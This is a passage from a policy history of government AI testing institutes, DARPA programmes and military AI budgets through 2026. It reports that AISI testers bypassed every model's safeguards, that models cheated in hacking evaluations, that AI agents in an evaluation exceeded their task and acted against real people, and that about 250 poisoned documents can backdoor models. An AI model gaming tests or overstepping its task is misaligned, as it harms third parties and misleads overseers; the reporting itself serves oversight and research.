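In February 2026 DARPA invited proposals for a third programme, Compositional Learning-And-Reasoning for AI Complex Systems Engineering (CLARA). *AI assurance the aim of new DARPA program* (Daigle, 2026) reports DARPA's complaint that the industry adds logical reasoning software to a language model as an extra, which leaves the system with weak assurance and few real safeguards. CLARA's researchers are to combine the two more closely, so that a system learns from data but people can check its conclusions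 as they would a proof. The approach revives part of the expert systems that DARPA funded in the 1980s, which could show the rules behind their answers but could not learn those rules from data.

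## 2023 to 2026: government institutes that test advanced AI models

While DARPA was still paying outside teams to explain and attack AI models, the British and American governments began to test the most advanced ones themselves. Less than a year after OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, both governments had announced institutes to examine systems like it.

Grants were a poor way to study the most capable models because a few companies had built them and kept them on their own computers. University researchers could question a model once it was public, but they usually couldn't examine it before release, switch off its safety features or compare its answers with secret intelligence about weapons. The White House later acknowledged that private firms had driven much of the previous decade's progress in AI, according to the American Institute of Physics.

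Some of the warnings about misuse came from AI companies. In July 2023 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, told a US Senate subcommittee that within two or three years AI might enable many more people to carry out large-scale biological attacks. Officials also worried about chemical weapons and hacking. Nobody had yet measured these risks well, which was a reason to start testing.

Models that anyone can download strengthened the case for early testing. According to MINT Lab's summary, Philip Zelikow, Eric Schmidt and two co-authors argued in 2024 that governments need to be able to evaluate models before release, because hostile users can retrain a published model and nobody can recall it. Schmidt had chaired America's national commission on AI.

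### The two institutes and the 2024 memorandum

The UK government set up a taskforce on advanced AI in April 2023 with £100 million and chose the technology investor Ian Hogarth to lead it. In November 2023, at a summit at Bletchley Park, the government turned the taskforce into the AI Safety Institute. The United States announced its own AI Safety Institute the same week and placed it in the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which had kept the hidden data for DARPA's speech tests and IARPA's backdoor tests. The two institutes agreed in April 2024 to test models jointly and share access to them. By May 2024 the UK institute had more than 30 technical researchers, including leaders from Google DeepMind and Oxford.

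President Biden gave the American institute formal duties in October 2024. The text of the Executive Office of the President's *National Security Memorandum on AI* (2024) divides the testing by subject and by secrecy, with a deadline for each agency:

| Agency | Duty | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| AI Safety Institute at NIST | Seek to test at least two advanced models before release for help with hacking, biological or chemical weapons, and for harmful autonomous behaviour | 180 days |
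| National Security Agency | Build the capacity for rapid classified tests of whether models could speed up cyberattacks | 120 days |
| Department of Energy | Seek to build the capacity to test for nuclear and radiological risks | 120 days |
| Energy, Homeland Security and the institute | Plan classified tests for chemical and biological threats | 210 days |

Agencies had to give their results to the institute within 30 days, as far as secrecy rules allowed, and the institute had to report to the president every year. Biden also told the defence, intelligence and science agencies to prioritise research on AI safety, including interpretability, and to use AI more themselves. The memorandum therefore covered all three aims of national security research on AI, but it kept the institute out of one of them by making agencies judge for themselves whether a model was suitable for national security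 use.

Companies did not have to take part in testing, and George Mason University's Center for Excellence in Government Cybersecurity Risk Management and Resilience questioned whether voluntary commitments would be enough. OpenAI and Anthropic had agreed to testing before Biden signed the memorandum, according to FedScoop. The British and American institutes published joint pre-release tests of Anthropic's upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet in November 2024 and of OpenAI's o1 in December. A voluntary system can work while companies see a benefit in it, but a company that expects a bad result can decline.

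Testing for weapons risks can also look like weapons research. Biden required the plan for chemical and biological tests to include safeguards so that nobody would mistake them for the development of offensive capabilities. Researchers at Los Alamos National Laboratory, which designs nuclear weapons, called for a large effort to study how AI can create threats. They think this is the only way to anticipate what adversaries might discover, according to Help Net Security's *Los Alamos researchers warn AI may upend national security*. Their argument is plausible, but a rival government could not easily tell whether such an effort was defensive.

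### How one evaluation works

The British institute, now the AI Security Institute (AISI), has published more about its methods than its American counterpart. In one study, it tested whether AI helps people without a scientific background plan viral recovery, the laboratory procedure for producing live virus. The study appears in AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, which it published in December 2025 after testing more than 30 models over two years.

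An evaluation starts with a threat model, which describes who might do harm, how, and what now stops them. Here the threat is a person with harmful intentions and no training. Such a person can already find a lot of biology online, so the test must measure how much a language model helps beyond an internet search. A threat model involving a state with its own laboratories would need a different test, because experts may gain little from advice that greatly helps a beginner.

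The evaluators then choose tasks that match the obstacles. AISI uses more than 280 open-ended questions on biology and a similar number on chemistry, covering subjects such as experiment design and laboratory techniques. It also sets longer tasks in which a model must write a protocol, the step-by-step instructions for an experiment. AI graders score each protocol from 1 to 10, and a score below 5 means it lacks at least one essential component. AISI checked the grading by testing some of the protocols in a laboratory.

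Scores mean little without a human baseline. People with PhDs or equivalent experience scored 38% on the biology questions and 48% on the chemistry questions. AISI reports each model's score relative to theirs:

relative score = (model's score − experts' score) / experts' score

In 2022 the best models scored 23% in biology, a relative score of about −0.4. By 2025 the best scored 61%, a relative score of about +0.6. Models also did almost 90% better at troubleshooting failed experiments than experts, who scored 44%. These comparisons show that models know a lot, but a person asking for help may misunderstand the answer or not know what to ask.

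AISI therefore measured "uplift", or how much a model helps a real user. It found that novices who used advanced models had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible protocol compared with novices who had only the internet. The 95% confidence interval was 2.8 to 7.9, so the difference is very unlikely to be due to chance.

Odds are the number of successes divided by the number of failures, so they differ from probability. If 10 in 100 internet users succeed, their odds are 10 to 90, or 0.11. Multiplying this by 4.7 gives odds of 0.52, or a probability of about 34%. If 40 in 100 internet users succeed, the same ratio gives a probability of about 76%. The ratio alone does not show how many novices could write a good protocol, which is what a security official would most want to know.

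The study is good evidence that models help beginners with planning. It does not show that a beginner could carry out the plan, which also takes materials, equipment and practical skill. AISI says that in other internal studies beginners succeeded at hard laboratory tasks with a model's help, and that those who used the model more did better. The second finding does not prove that using the model more helped, because more determined people may both ask more questions and work more carefully.

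Public models also have safeguards meant to block dangerous requests. AISI's staff test these by posing as attackers, and they have found a way around the safeguards of every system they have tried, though this is getting harder in some areas. An expert needed 10 minutes to bypass one model's safeguards against dangerous biological requests, but more than seven hours for a model released six months later. AISI found almost no relation between a model's general ability and its resistance to attack (R² = 0.097), so resistance seems to depend on how much work a company puts into it.

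Tests can underestimate or overestimate a model's abilities. When AISI spent two weeks improving the software tools around one model, the model's score on a set of hacking tasks rose by nearly 10 percentage points, so a quick test can miss what a determined attacker would get from the same model. AISI also reported in July 2026 that it had found cheating in all of its evaluations of hacking ability, and a model that reaches the answer by an unintended shortcut may look more skilled than it is. Outside scientists cannot easily check these results because AISI keeps its most sensitive tasks secret to prevent misuse.

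### Safety becomes security

At the Munich Security Conference in February 2025, the British technology secretary, Peter Kyle, renamed the institute the AI Security Institute. In a letter to the chair of a parliamentary committee, Kyle (2025) wrote that the new name better reflected the institute's focus on serious risks such as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse. eWeek's *UK Renames AI Body, Signaling Shift Toward Innovation Over Safety* reports that the institute would set up a team on criminal misuse with the Home Office, and work with the defence ministry's laboratory, the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) and the Laboratory for AI Security Research. The government also said that the institute would "not focus on bias or freedom of speech", according to GovInsider's *UK pivots from preventive to defensive stance with rebranded AI institute*.

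Fortune (2025) reported that Hogarth, who chaired the institute, insisted its focus had been on security from the start. The institute's testing supports his claim fairly well, but its official remit does not, because in 2023 the government promised to examine risks ranging from bias and misinformation to the loss of human control over AI.

The argument for a security focus is that these harms could be the most serious, and that the state knows things about them that universities and companies don't. A small institute also does better work when it limits itself to a few questions. In his department's statement to Parliament, *AI Security Institute* (DSIT, 2025), Kyle added a political reason, that democracies must keep their lead in AI to protect their values.

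Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, which studies the social effects of AI, was "deeply concerned" that the government had dropped work on bias, according to The Independent's *Experts 'deeply concerned' as Government agency drops focus on bias in AI*. AI Now criticised the new partnership with the defence laboratory as a sign that Britain was turning towards military uses of advanced AI. It considers such uses risky because the models themselves have security flaws.

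The institute's later publications partly address the first criticism. It has continued to study social effects, including how chatbots inform voters, why they flatter users and how well they change people's minds, but bias is not one of its main subjects. The second criticism is harder to assess because the institute's work for the armed forces, if it does any, may never become public.

The American change, in June 2025, was sharper in tone. In the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick*, Lutnick complained that people had used national security as a pretext for "censorship and regulations". He turned the institute into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), still inside NIST, which would concentrate on "demonstrable risks, such as cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical weapons". His list leaves out the risk of models acting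 autonomously, which Biden's memorandum had included, and harms to civil rights, which it had included where appropriate.

CAISI gained some new duties because of rivalry with other states. It was to assess foreign AI systems, look for backdoors in them (the problem IARPA's TrojAI programme had studied), and resist foreign rules that the administration considered burdensome. Carvao (2025) saw a turn from long-term risk and public accountability towards speed and competitiveness. MacKenzie, in *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation*, argued that the core mission was continuing under a new name. MacKenzie was right about testing American models for weapons and hacking risks, which continued. Carvao's description fits the rest of CAISI's work better, since an office that promotes an industry's standards abroad has a reason to go easy on that industry.

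### Budgets, grants and published research

The American institute receives $10 million a year, about an eighth of the British institute's budget, according to AP's *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026). That puts the British budget at roughly $80 million.

American lawmakers have tried to narrow the gap. In June 2026 a House committee approved a bill by the Republican Jay Obernolte to put the centre into law and authorise funding for it, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). In November, with Democrats due to take control in January, House Republicans still hoped to pass AI legislation that Obernolte had co-written. It would allow the centre $100 million a year from 2027 to 2029, according to the Russian newspaper Vedomosti's *Республиканцы в США пытаются закрепить слабое регулирование ИИ* (2026).

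Britain also pays outside researchers. These are the main schemes:

- **Systemic safety grants** pay for research on how society can withstand risks from AI. AISI offered up to £200,000 a project and chose 20 in April 2025, so the round cost at most £4 million.
- **The Alignment Project** supports research on making AI systems behave as their developers and users intend. AISI announced the first 60 projects in February 2026, when new partners raised the total fund to £27 million. If the whole sum went to these projects, they would receive £450,000 each on average.
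- **The Laboratory for AI Security Research** brings universities and security agencies together to study attacks on AI and with AI. The government launched it in November 2024 with an initial £8.22 million. It is a separate body from AISI.

The Alignment Project shows how broadly a security institute can define its subject. Alignment concerns what a model does on its own, whereas most of the threats in Kyle's letter involve people misusing a model. AISI treats the two as connected because a model that escapes human control could also carry out a cyberattack.

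Until December 2025, AISI mainly shared its results with government and AI companies, according to its *5 key findings from our first Frontier AI Trends Report*. It has also published substantial open research, including a study of AI persuasion in the journal Science and several papers at NeurIPS 2025. AISI, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute also found that about 250 poisoned training documents could plant a backdoor in models of very different sizes. Developers had tended to assume that an attacker would need to poison a fixed share of the data, which would be much harder for a large model.

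AISI's software may have spread further than its papers. In 2024 it released Inspect, a free toolkit for running evaluations, and it later added dozens of ready-made tests. ControlArena, released in October 2025, lets researchers test ways to keep an untrustworthy model from doing damage. As with the tools from DARPA's GARD programme, other researchers can use this software without a grant or special access to a company's models.

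### Claude Mythos Preview and the tests of 2026

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model that it considered too good at hacking for general release. Through Project Glasswing, it gave selected organisations access so that they could find and fix flaws in their own software. No law or official order required Anthropic to restrict access.

AISI soon published the results of its own tests in *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*. In capture-the-flag exercises, a model has to exploit a weakness in a computer system to retrieve a hidden piece of text. Mythos Preview succeeded in 73% of the expert-level exercises. No model could complete exercises at that level before April 2025.

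Real attacks require many such steps in a row, so AISI also uses cyber ranges, which are simulated networks. One of them, The Last Ones, has 32 steps from first exploration to full control of a company's network, and AISI estimates that a human expert would need 20 hours to finish it. Mythos Preview finished it in three of ten attempts and averaged 22 steps. The next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16 steps and never finished.

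AISI called Mythos Preview a step up in a field that was already improving quickly, and concluded that it could at least attack small, weakly defended company networks once given access. The model failed on a second range, Cooling Tower, which simulates an industrial control system. It got stuck in the ordinary IT parts, so the failure does not show that it is bad at attacking industrial equipment. AISI also warned that its ranges had no active defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms, so it could not say whether the model would succeed against a well-defended target.

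Within about a month, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had also solved one of the ranges. Anthropic's restriction could delay access only to its own model.

AISI's results on whole simulated attacks through 2026 were as follows.

| Reported | Model | Range | Successful attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| April | Claude Mythos Preview | The Last Ones | 3 of 10 |
| May | Claude Mythos Preview, newer version | The Last Ones | 6 of 10 |
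| May | Claude Mythos Preview, newer version | Cooling Tower, an industrial control system | 3 of 10 |
| December | GPT-5.6 Sol | Zero Energy | None |
| December | GPT-6 Astra | Zero Energy | 11 of 11 |
| December | GPT-6.2 Astra | Zero Energy | 12 of 12 |

*Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests* (Shah, 2026) quotes May figures from AISI that suggest the success rate on The Last Ones doubled in a month, but ten attempts are too few to be sure. A model that succeeds 45% of the time would succeed three times or fewer in about a quarter of ten-attempt trials, and six times or more in about another quarter. The success on Cooling Tower is more informative because, as The Decoder noted, no model had finished that range before.

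In August 2026 AISI disclosed that AI agents with internet access had gone beyond their task during a hacking evaluation and acted against real people and organisations. AISI paused its riskiest tests. According to its *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026), it restricted internet access, began monitoring evaluations as they ran and reconsidered their design before resuming most of the work around the end of September. The threat model for these tests had been a criminal directing a model, and the incident added the possibility that a model causes harm that the people in charge don't intend.

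To address the weakness of its earlier cyber ranges, AISI spent five months building Zero Energy, a better-protected network, with the security company SpecterOps and advice from the NCSC. AISI deliberately planned no route through it. Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* (2026) reports that AISI predicted no model released in 2026 would break in. GPT-6.2 Astra broke in on its first attempt, and its fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra.

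Twelve successes out of twelve are much firmer evidence than three out of ten. If the model's true success rate were below 78%, it would get a perfect score less than 5% of the time. AISI also saw the two models form hypotheses, design experiments and build their own tools, behavior it had not seen on earlier ranges.

The conditions still favoured the attacker. AISI had switched off the models' safeguards, one of the usual Windows protections would not run in the simulation, and no security team was watching. A set-up error also let the models start further inside the network than AISI had planned, though without any passwords (Mathur, *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*, 2026). But the test may also understate the danger, because the models worked alone (AISI, *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy*, 2026) and a skilled person directing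 one might do better. AISI did not measure this, so the result has no equivalent of the uplift figure in its biology study.

British officials responded mainly with advice. Peter Haigh of the NCSC told organisations to fix vulnerabilities within hours instead of days and to take offline any old systems they could not protect. He also warned that the test did not prove AI can reliably break into any well-protected organisation, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities* (2026). Prime Minister Andy Burnham, who spoke of a "tipping point" the day before AISI published the result, promised to put AI at the top of the agenda when Britain leads the G20 in 2027, according to The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026).

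The United States moved control of the testing closer to the president. Around April 2026, at about the time of the Mythos announcement, Lutnick invited two White House officials to help run the centre. In October the administration planned to move three of the centre's senior staff to the White House, and a White House official blamed poor coordination with the Commerce Department, according to CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026). The official did not mention Mythos, so any link between the model and these changes is only a guess.

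By then the centre had become the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), a name that included "super intelligence", the administration's preferred term for AI. It had no permanent leader, because one director had lost the job within days in April and the next had resigned after a few months. In July the British and American institutes were still publishing together. NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reported their test, in which Kimi K3, a Chinese model, trailed the leading American models at hacking. In August members of Congress asked why the centre had stopped releasing its reports.

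Supporters of the move told AP that a place near the president could bring the centre prominence and money. Amos Toh, who has also written about Project Maven's targeting software, told AP that the administration was treating model safety as a matter for executive secrecy, at the expense of privacy, civil rights and consumer protection. The silence since the summer supports his concern about secrecy. Classified testing is useful, and the 2024 memorandum provided for it, but Biden also kept an unclassified institute whose findings companies and the public could use.

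Many security professionals want the government to do more testing of its own. *AI and the Future of National Security* (Tkeshelashvili, Verma and colleagues, 2026) surveyed more than 100 American practitioners and found agreement that the government lacks a dedicated, independent capacity to test AI systems. In the foreword, Jack Shanahan, the general who directed Project Maven, and his co-author recalled that the Pentagon's early algorithms failed where the data was dirtiest and the testing weakest.

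## 2022 to 2026: war in Europe, larger AI budgets and proposed cuts to basic research

Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in February 2022 began a long war in which both armies used very large numbers of drones and jammers. Officials in NATO countries had argued for years about what AI might do in battle. They could now watch cheap machines fail and improve from month to month, and changed their budgets partly because of what they saw.

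### What officials concluded from Ukraine

Jamming made expensive Western weapons much less effective. Researchers at the Royal United Services Institute, a London think tank, estimated in May 2023 that Ukraine was losing about 10,000 drones a month, many of them to electronic warfare, which blocks or falsifies radio and satellite signals. A year later, the Washington Post reported that fewer than one in ten American satellite-guided Excalibur shells were hitting their targets.

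A pilot usually flies a small attack drone by watching its video and steering it by radio. A jammer near the target often breaks this link in the last few hundred metres. One remedy is a fibre-optic cable that unwinds behind the drone, which jammers cannot block but which adds weight and limits range. Alternatively, the pilot can mark the target, and AI running on a small computer on the drone follows it in the camera image after the radio link is lost.

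Kateryna Bondar of the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, reported in 2025 that such AI guidance raised the share of drones that hit their targets from 10–20% to 70–80%. An attacker would need about seven drones per hit on average at a 15% hit rate but only 1.3 at 75%, so the software could save a lot of money even if it doubled the price of each drone. However, the percentages are wartime estimates made without a controlled comparison, and crews may have kept the better drones for easier targets. Ukraine bought about 10,000 drones with AI guidance in 2024, out of nearly two million.

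Ukraine also automated part of its search for targets. Its defence ministry says that software called Avengers finds about 12,000 pieces of Russian equipment a week in drone video. The ministry has not said how many of these detections are false, just as the Pentagon did not for Project Maven in 2017. Another Ukrainian system, OCHI, had collected about two million hours of combat video by the end of 2024. Developers need such recordings to train and test recognition software, and few other armies have a comparable collection.

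American officials concluded that they needed many cheap drones that could keep working without a radio link. In August 2023 the Defense Department announced Replicator, an effort to field thousands of autonomous systems within two years. The need to work without a link matters more for AI research than the need for numbers, because autonomy lets a drone continue its mission when its signal is jammed. It also means that a human has to make the decision to attack earlier. A pilot who marks a target and then loses the link can no longer call off the attack if a civilian walks into view.

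The Senate Appropriations Committee's *Explanatory Statement for the Department of Defense Appropriations Bill, 2027* criticised the "slow and incomplete application of lessons from modern battlefields" in American training and doctrine.

### European and NATO money

The European Union had started paying for military research shortly before the invasion. The European Defence Fund has about €8 billion for 2021 to 2027, roughly a third of it for research and the rest for developing equipment. Companies and institutes from at least three countries normally have to apply together. The fund does not cover lethal autonomous weapons that do not allow meaningful human control over decisions to strike, with an exception for some defensive systems.

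The fund spends about €1 billion a year on all subjects. It spreads its AI projects among categories such as sensors, air combat and digital technology, so it has no clear total for AI. The European Commission says that it invests about €1 billion a year in AI through its civilian programmes alone. Civilian money therefore probably pays for far more European AI research than the defence fund does, and whether military projects may use that money matters more than the size of the fund.

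Horizon Europe, the EU's main research programme, has about €93.5 billion for 2021 to 2027 and by law must focus exclusively on civilian uses. In January 2024 the Commission published three options for future funding: keep civilian and defence research separate, drop the civilian restriction in parts of the next programme, or create a separate fund for dual-use research. Many universities preferred the first. In April 2025 the Commission proposed letting the European Innovation Council, which invests in start-ups, support companies with military products. The European Parliament and member states agreed on a version of the proposal later that year.

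In July 2025 the European Commission proposed €175 billion for the next Horizon programme, which would start in 2028 and admit projects with potential military uses. A laboratory working on navigation without satellites could then apply to the same programme whether the work was meant for ambulances or attack drones. However, more of universities' civilian work may come under export controls and security checks.

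NATO has instead looked for companies. Its Defence Innovation Accelerator for the North Atlantic (DIANA) gives each start-up it selects about €100,000 at first, and up to €300,000 more if the work goes well. DIANA chose 150 companies for its 2026 programme, so the first payments come to about €15 million across all technologies. The separate NATO Innovation Fund can invest €1 billion of member governments' money. In 2025 NATO also bought a version of the Maven Smart System from Palantir. Such a purchase can give commanders AI tools far sooner than a research grant can.

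Britain announced in its 2025 defence review that it would spend more than £1 billion on a "digital targeting web" to connect sensors, commanders and weapons by 2027. The EU's €150 billion loan scheme for defence purchases, adopted in May 2025, also covers military AI. These sums are much larger than the research grants, and most of the money will pay for equipment and software.

### China's plan and its military purchases

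China has kept the broad approach of its 2017 AI plan. In August 2025 the State Council issued its "AI Plus" policy, which set a target for AI agents and smart devices to reach more than 70% of their potential users by 2027 and more than 90% by 2030. The five-year plan that China's legislature approved in March 2026 continues this effort to put AI into industry, science and public services. It also continues the military's plan to make its forces "intelligentised", the Chinese term for warfare in which AI supports sensing, decisions and unmanned weapons.

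Tender notices give a better idea of what the Chinese military buys. In 2021 researchers at Georgetown University's CSET used purchasing records from 2020 to estimate that it was spending more than $1.6 billion a year on AI, roughly as much as the United States at the time. A later CSET study collected 2,857 AI-related award notices from 2023 and 2024, with 1,560 different winners. State-owned defence groups were among the leading suppliers, but many younger private companies and universities also won contracts.

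The spread of winners is some evidence that military-civil fusion has opened Chinese military purchasing to new suppliers. It does not show whether the products worked or how much the Chinese military spent, because notices often leave out prices. In February 2025 the state-owned arms maker Norinco showed a military vehicle that ran on DeepSeek's AI model and could drive itself at 50 kilometres an hour. As with the Army vehicle that DARPA demonstrated in 1985, the demonstration gives little evidence of how the vehicle would perform in combat.

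Defense One's *Budget would cut Pentagon research by one-third. Can industry compensate?* (2026) reports that China's government allocated $569 billion to research and engineering in the previous year. That figure is close to research spending across China's whole economy, most of which comes from companies, so it is not comparable to an American government budget.

### The reasons Washington gave

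The Trump administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 listed more than 90 federal actions and presented global dominance in AI as a national security necessity. Most of the plan concerned faster adoption, data centres and exports. It also told DARPA to lead a programme on AI interpretability, control and robustness to attack, because officials cannot safely use a model in defence if nobody can predict its behaviour. DARPA's earlier XAI and GARD programmes had the same rationale.

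In November 2025 President Trump signed an executive order launching the Genesis Mission. The Department of Energy runs the programme, which is meant to combine the government's supercomputers and scientific data in one platform where AI models can plan and analyse experiments. In the order, Trump compared it to the Manhattan Project and justified it on grounds of energy, scientific leadership and national security. Many of the problems it covers, such as fusion and new materials, are civilian, but the department also designs and maintains nuclear weapons.

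Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth's AI strategy of January 2026 called for an "AI-first" fighting force and set up seven "pace-setting projects", ranging from drone swarms to AI agents for office work. Hegseth argued for speed against rivals, writing that the danger of moving too slowly was greater than the danger of imperfectly aligned AI. He also wanted contracts to permit any lawful use of a company's models, which was the central demand in the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic.

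In September 2026, AI companies signed voluntary commitments at the White House that addressed a different danger, the one posed by their own models. Reuters reported in December that six companies had agreed to form safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the year. The commitments are not legally binding, but they were a noticeable change for an administration that had spent the previous year removing conditions on AI developers.

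### The 2027 request for AI and drones

The administration asked for $1.45 trillion for defence in fiscal year 2027, an increase of 44%. The Department of War's *FY2027 Budget Request Overview Book* assigns $58.5 billion of it to AI and to joint command and control, which means connecting the sensors and commanders of all the services. The document itemises most of that sum:

| Purpose | Billions of dollars | Share of the $58.5 billion |
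|---|---|---|
| Government-owned AI computing infrastructure | 46.0 | 79% |
| Putting existing AI into weapons, workflows and offices | 6.8 | 12% |
| Maven Smart System and Joint Fires Network | 2.3 | 4% |
| Research and development of new AI methods | 2.2 | 4% |

The research share is small, and even the $2.2 billion covers development for "military and business purposes". The infrastructure money would pay for shared data centres and portable computing units for troops. These would replace scattered groups of processors, which the Department of War's *Mandatory Budget Overview* (2026) calls inefficient and unsustainable.

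None of the $46 billion for AI infrastructure, the Pentagon's largest AI project, is in the research budget. The Department of War's research tables list every one-time item in the defence-wide account, and the AI infrastructure is not among them, so the money must be in the procurement and operations accounts.

The reverse is true of drones. The administration asked for $53.6 billion for "Drone Dominance", and all of it is in the research budget, under prototypes (category 6.4). The money has five purposes:

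| Purpose | Billions of dollars |
|---|---|
| Buying drones and assuring manufacturers of future orders | 16.9 |
| Defending against hostile drones, including at more than 250 sites | 14.4 |
| Supplying forces under attack | 13.5 |
| Autonomous systems that work together | 4.5 |
| Training, exercises and maintenance | 4.3 |

Only the $4.5 billion for cooperating machines is clearly close to AI research. The Defense Autonomous Warfare Group, which would receive the whole sum, including that $4.5 billion, had a budget of $226 million in 2026. Its budget would grow more than 240-fold in a year, and no agency could spend that much on experiments.

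The drone figures are also easy to count twice, because the $53.6 billion overlaps with both the $54.0 billion for autonomous systems and the $20.6 billion for defence against drones in the overview book. Those last two amounts add up to about $75 billion, in line with the total in the Department of War's *Budget Overview* (2026). At the budget briefing, Jay Hurst, the department's acting chief financial officer, explained the sum by saying that drones were "rapidly reshaping the modern battlefield" (Department of War, *Honorable Jay Hurst and Lt. Gen. Steven Whitney Hold Press Briefing*).

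The total budget for what the Pentagon calls research, development, test and evaluation would rise from $210.4 billion to $343.7 billion. Besides the drones, it includes $40.6 billion for critical minerals and industrial supply chains. These two items make up more than a quarter of the total, and much of the money would buy things or build factories.

### How far basic and applied research would fall

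Defense One reported that basic research would lose $3.7 billion, including $2.6 billion from the Space Force. Neither number can be right, because the whole department had $2.35 billion for basic research in 2026 and the Space Force had $36 million. The official tables show a cut of $207 million.

The figures below are in millions of dollars. They come from the official tables and, for the Navy and Air Force, from the University of Washington's *More Information on the Administration Budget Request* (2026).

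| Account | Basic, 2026 enacted | Basic, 2027 request | Applied, 2026 enacted | Applied, 2027 request |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Army | 525 | 396 | 1,524 | 914 |
| Navy | 597 | 525 | 1,335 | 935 |
| Air Force | 407 | 387 | 1,596 | 1,258 |
| Space Force | 36 | 35 | 277 | 234 |
| DARPA and other defence-wide agencies | 786 | 800 | 2,427 | 2,746 |
| Total | 2,352 | 2,145 | 7,159 | 6,088 |

Basic research would fall by 9% and applied research by 15%. The University of Washington gives the correct totals but lists a $319 million cut in defence-wide applied research, where the tables show an increase of that amount. The error matters because that account includes DARPA, one of the main funders of AI research.

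The size of the proposed cut depends on the starting point. A 2025 tax and spending law gave the Pentagon one-time money, including $50 million for basic research and $782 million for applied research in 2026. If the 2026 totals include that money, basic research would fall by 11% and applied research by 23%. Basic research would fall by 20% from its 2025 level, but the 2025 figure includes $326 million in a line called "Defense-Wide Resources" that appears in no other year. Without that line, the fall since 2025 would be 9%.

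Comparing one request with the next is a fairer test of the department's intentions. The Department of War asked for $2,256 million for basic research in 2026 and $5,769 million for applied research. Congress then added about $1.4 billion to the applied request. The 2027 request for applied research is 6% higher than the 2026 request, so the apparent cut consists entirely of money that Congress had added and the department did not ask to keep. The 2027 request for basic research is 5% lower than the 2026 request, a modest but real reduction in what the department wanted.

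Reclassification explains less of the decline. DARPA moved its basic research under a new title in 2026, but the amount hardly changed, from $366 million in 2025 to $345 million, and it would rise to $388 million in 2027. The Army's three AI research lines have no 2027 request. It is harder to tell whether their work was moved, but most of the headings that could have taken it over are shrinking too. Applied research on soldier equipment would fall from $224 million to $68 million, and on combat vehicles from $169 million to $71 million. Some of the AI work may have continued under another name, but probably not all of it.

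The Army would spend more on the problems that the war in Ukraine exposed. Its advanced technology funding for defence against small drones would rise from $8 million to $157 million, and for electronic warfare from $86 million to $156 million. Both lines are in category 6.3, which is one step closer to equipment than applied research. The Army's science budget would therefore shift from general knowledge, including its small programme of basic research on AI, towards known threats.

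Across the whole department, advanced technology development (category 6.3) would receive $17.4 billion, compared with $12.1 billion in regular funds in 2026. The department could therefore say that its science and technology budget was growing, from $21.6 billion to $25.7 billion, while the two categories that matter most to universities shrank.

### What Congress did

The AI and drone requests depend more than most on Congress passing a separate bill. The administration asked for the $46 billion for AI infrastructure and the $53.6 billion for drones as mandatory funds in a $350 billion reconciliation bill, which the Senate can pass with a simple majority. According to the Congressional Research Service, Hurst said the department chose this route for one-time increases and for more freedom over when to spend the money. Without that bill, the $58.5 billion for AI and command systems would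 shrink to $12.5 billion at most.

Neither appropriations committee accepted the plan. The House committee approved its bill in June by 34 votes to 27 and called the reconciliation strategy "risky and uncoordinated", according to MeriTalk's *House Panel Advances $1.1T FY 2027 Defense Spending Bill*. The committee gave the Defense Autonomous Warfare Group $1 billion, the amount the administration had requested in regular funds.

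The Senate committee released its version in November. It moved nearly $69 billion of the one-time requests into the regular budget so that programmes would not depend on a single payment. MeriTalk's *Senate Panel Seeks to Shift Nearly $69B in Defense Funding* names missile defence, autonomous systems and munitions among the priorities the senators would fund this way. The Senate Appropriations Committee's *Defense, 2027* lists $6.2 billion for drones and counter-drone work, including an extra $3 billion for the autonomous warfare group. The $6.2 billion is large by past standards but only about 12% of the $53.6 billion.

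Hegseth promised to keep pressing for at least $350 billion whatever the result of the midterm elections, according to Defense Daily's *House Appropriators Pass Energy And Water Bill With Less NNSA Funds*. Democrats then won both houses. A reconciliation bill needs only a majority, but the president's party will not have one from January 2027, so the AI infrastructure money will be hard to obtain in anything like the form requested.

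Basic research has better prospects. Congress gave the department more than it requested for 2026 in both basic and applied research, and Whitehair and Johnson found the same pattern for basic research since 2010. The 2027 request shows what the administration wants but is a poor forecast of what laboratories will receive.

### Where universities could still gain

DARPA is the clearest exception to the cuts. Its basic research line would grow by 12% and its applied research by about 21% over regular 2026 funding, and its total budget would pass $5 billion. University AI researchers could gain from this even as the armed services' grants decline. But a DARPA programme runs for a few years towards a target the agency sets, while the services' research offices more often support a professor's own idea.

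DARPA's AI Forge inquiry of June 2026 suggests that the agency wants more from universities. Funding will take time to follow, judging by the Artificial Intelligence Quantified programme, which made its awards about eleven months after its call for proposals.

The services pay for university teams mainly through a budget line called University Research Initiatives. For 2026 the Army had $77 million of regular money in this line and a temporary $28 million from the 2025 law. The 2027 request is $63 million, 18% below the regular amount and 40% below the total. Army funding for research centres that universities run with industry would fall by 26%. The Space Force's university line would stay at about $14 million, and the department's education programme, which supports science students and teaching, would grow by 4%.

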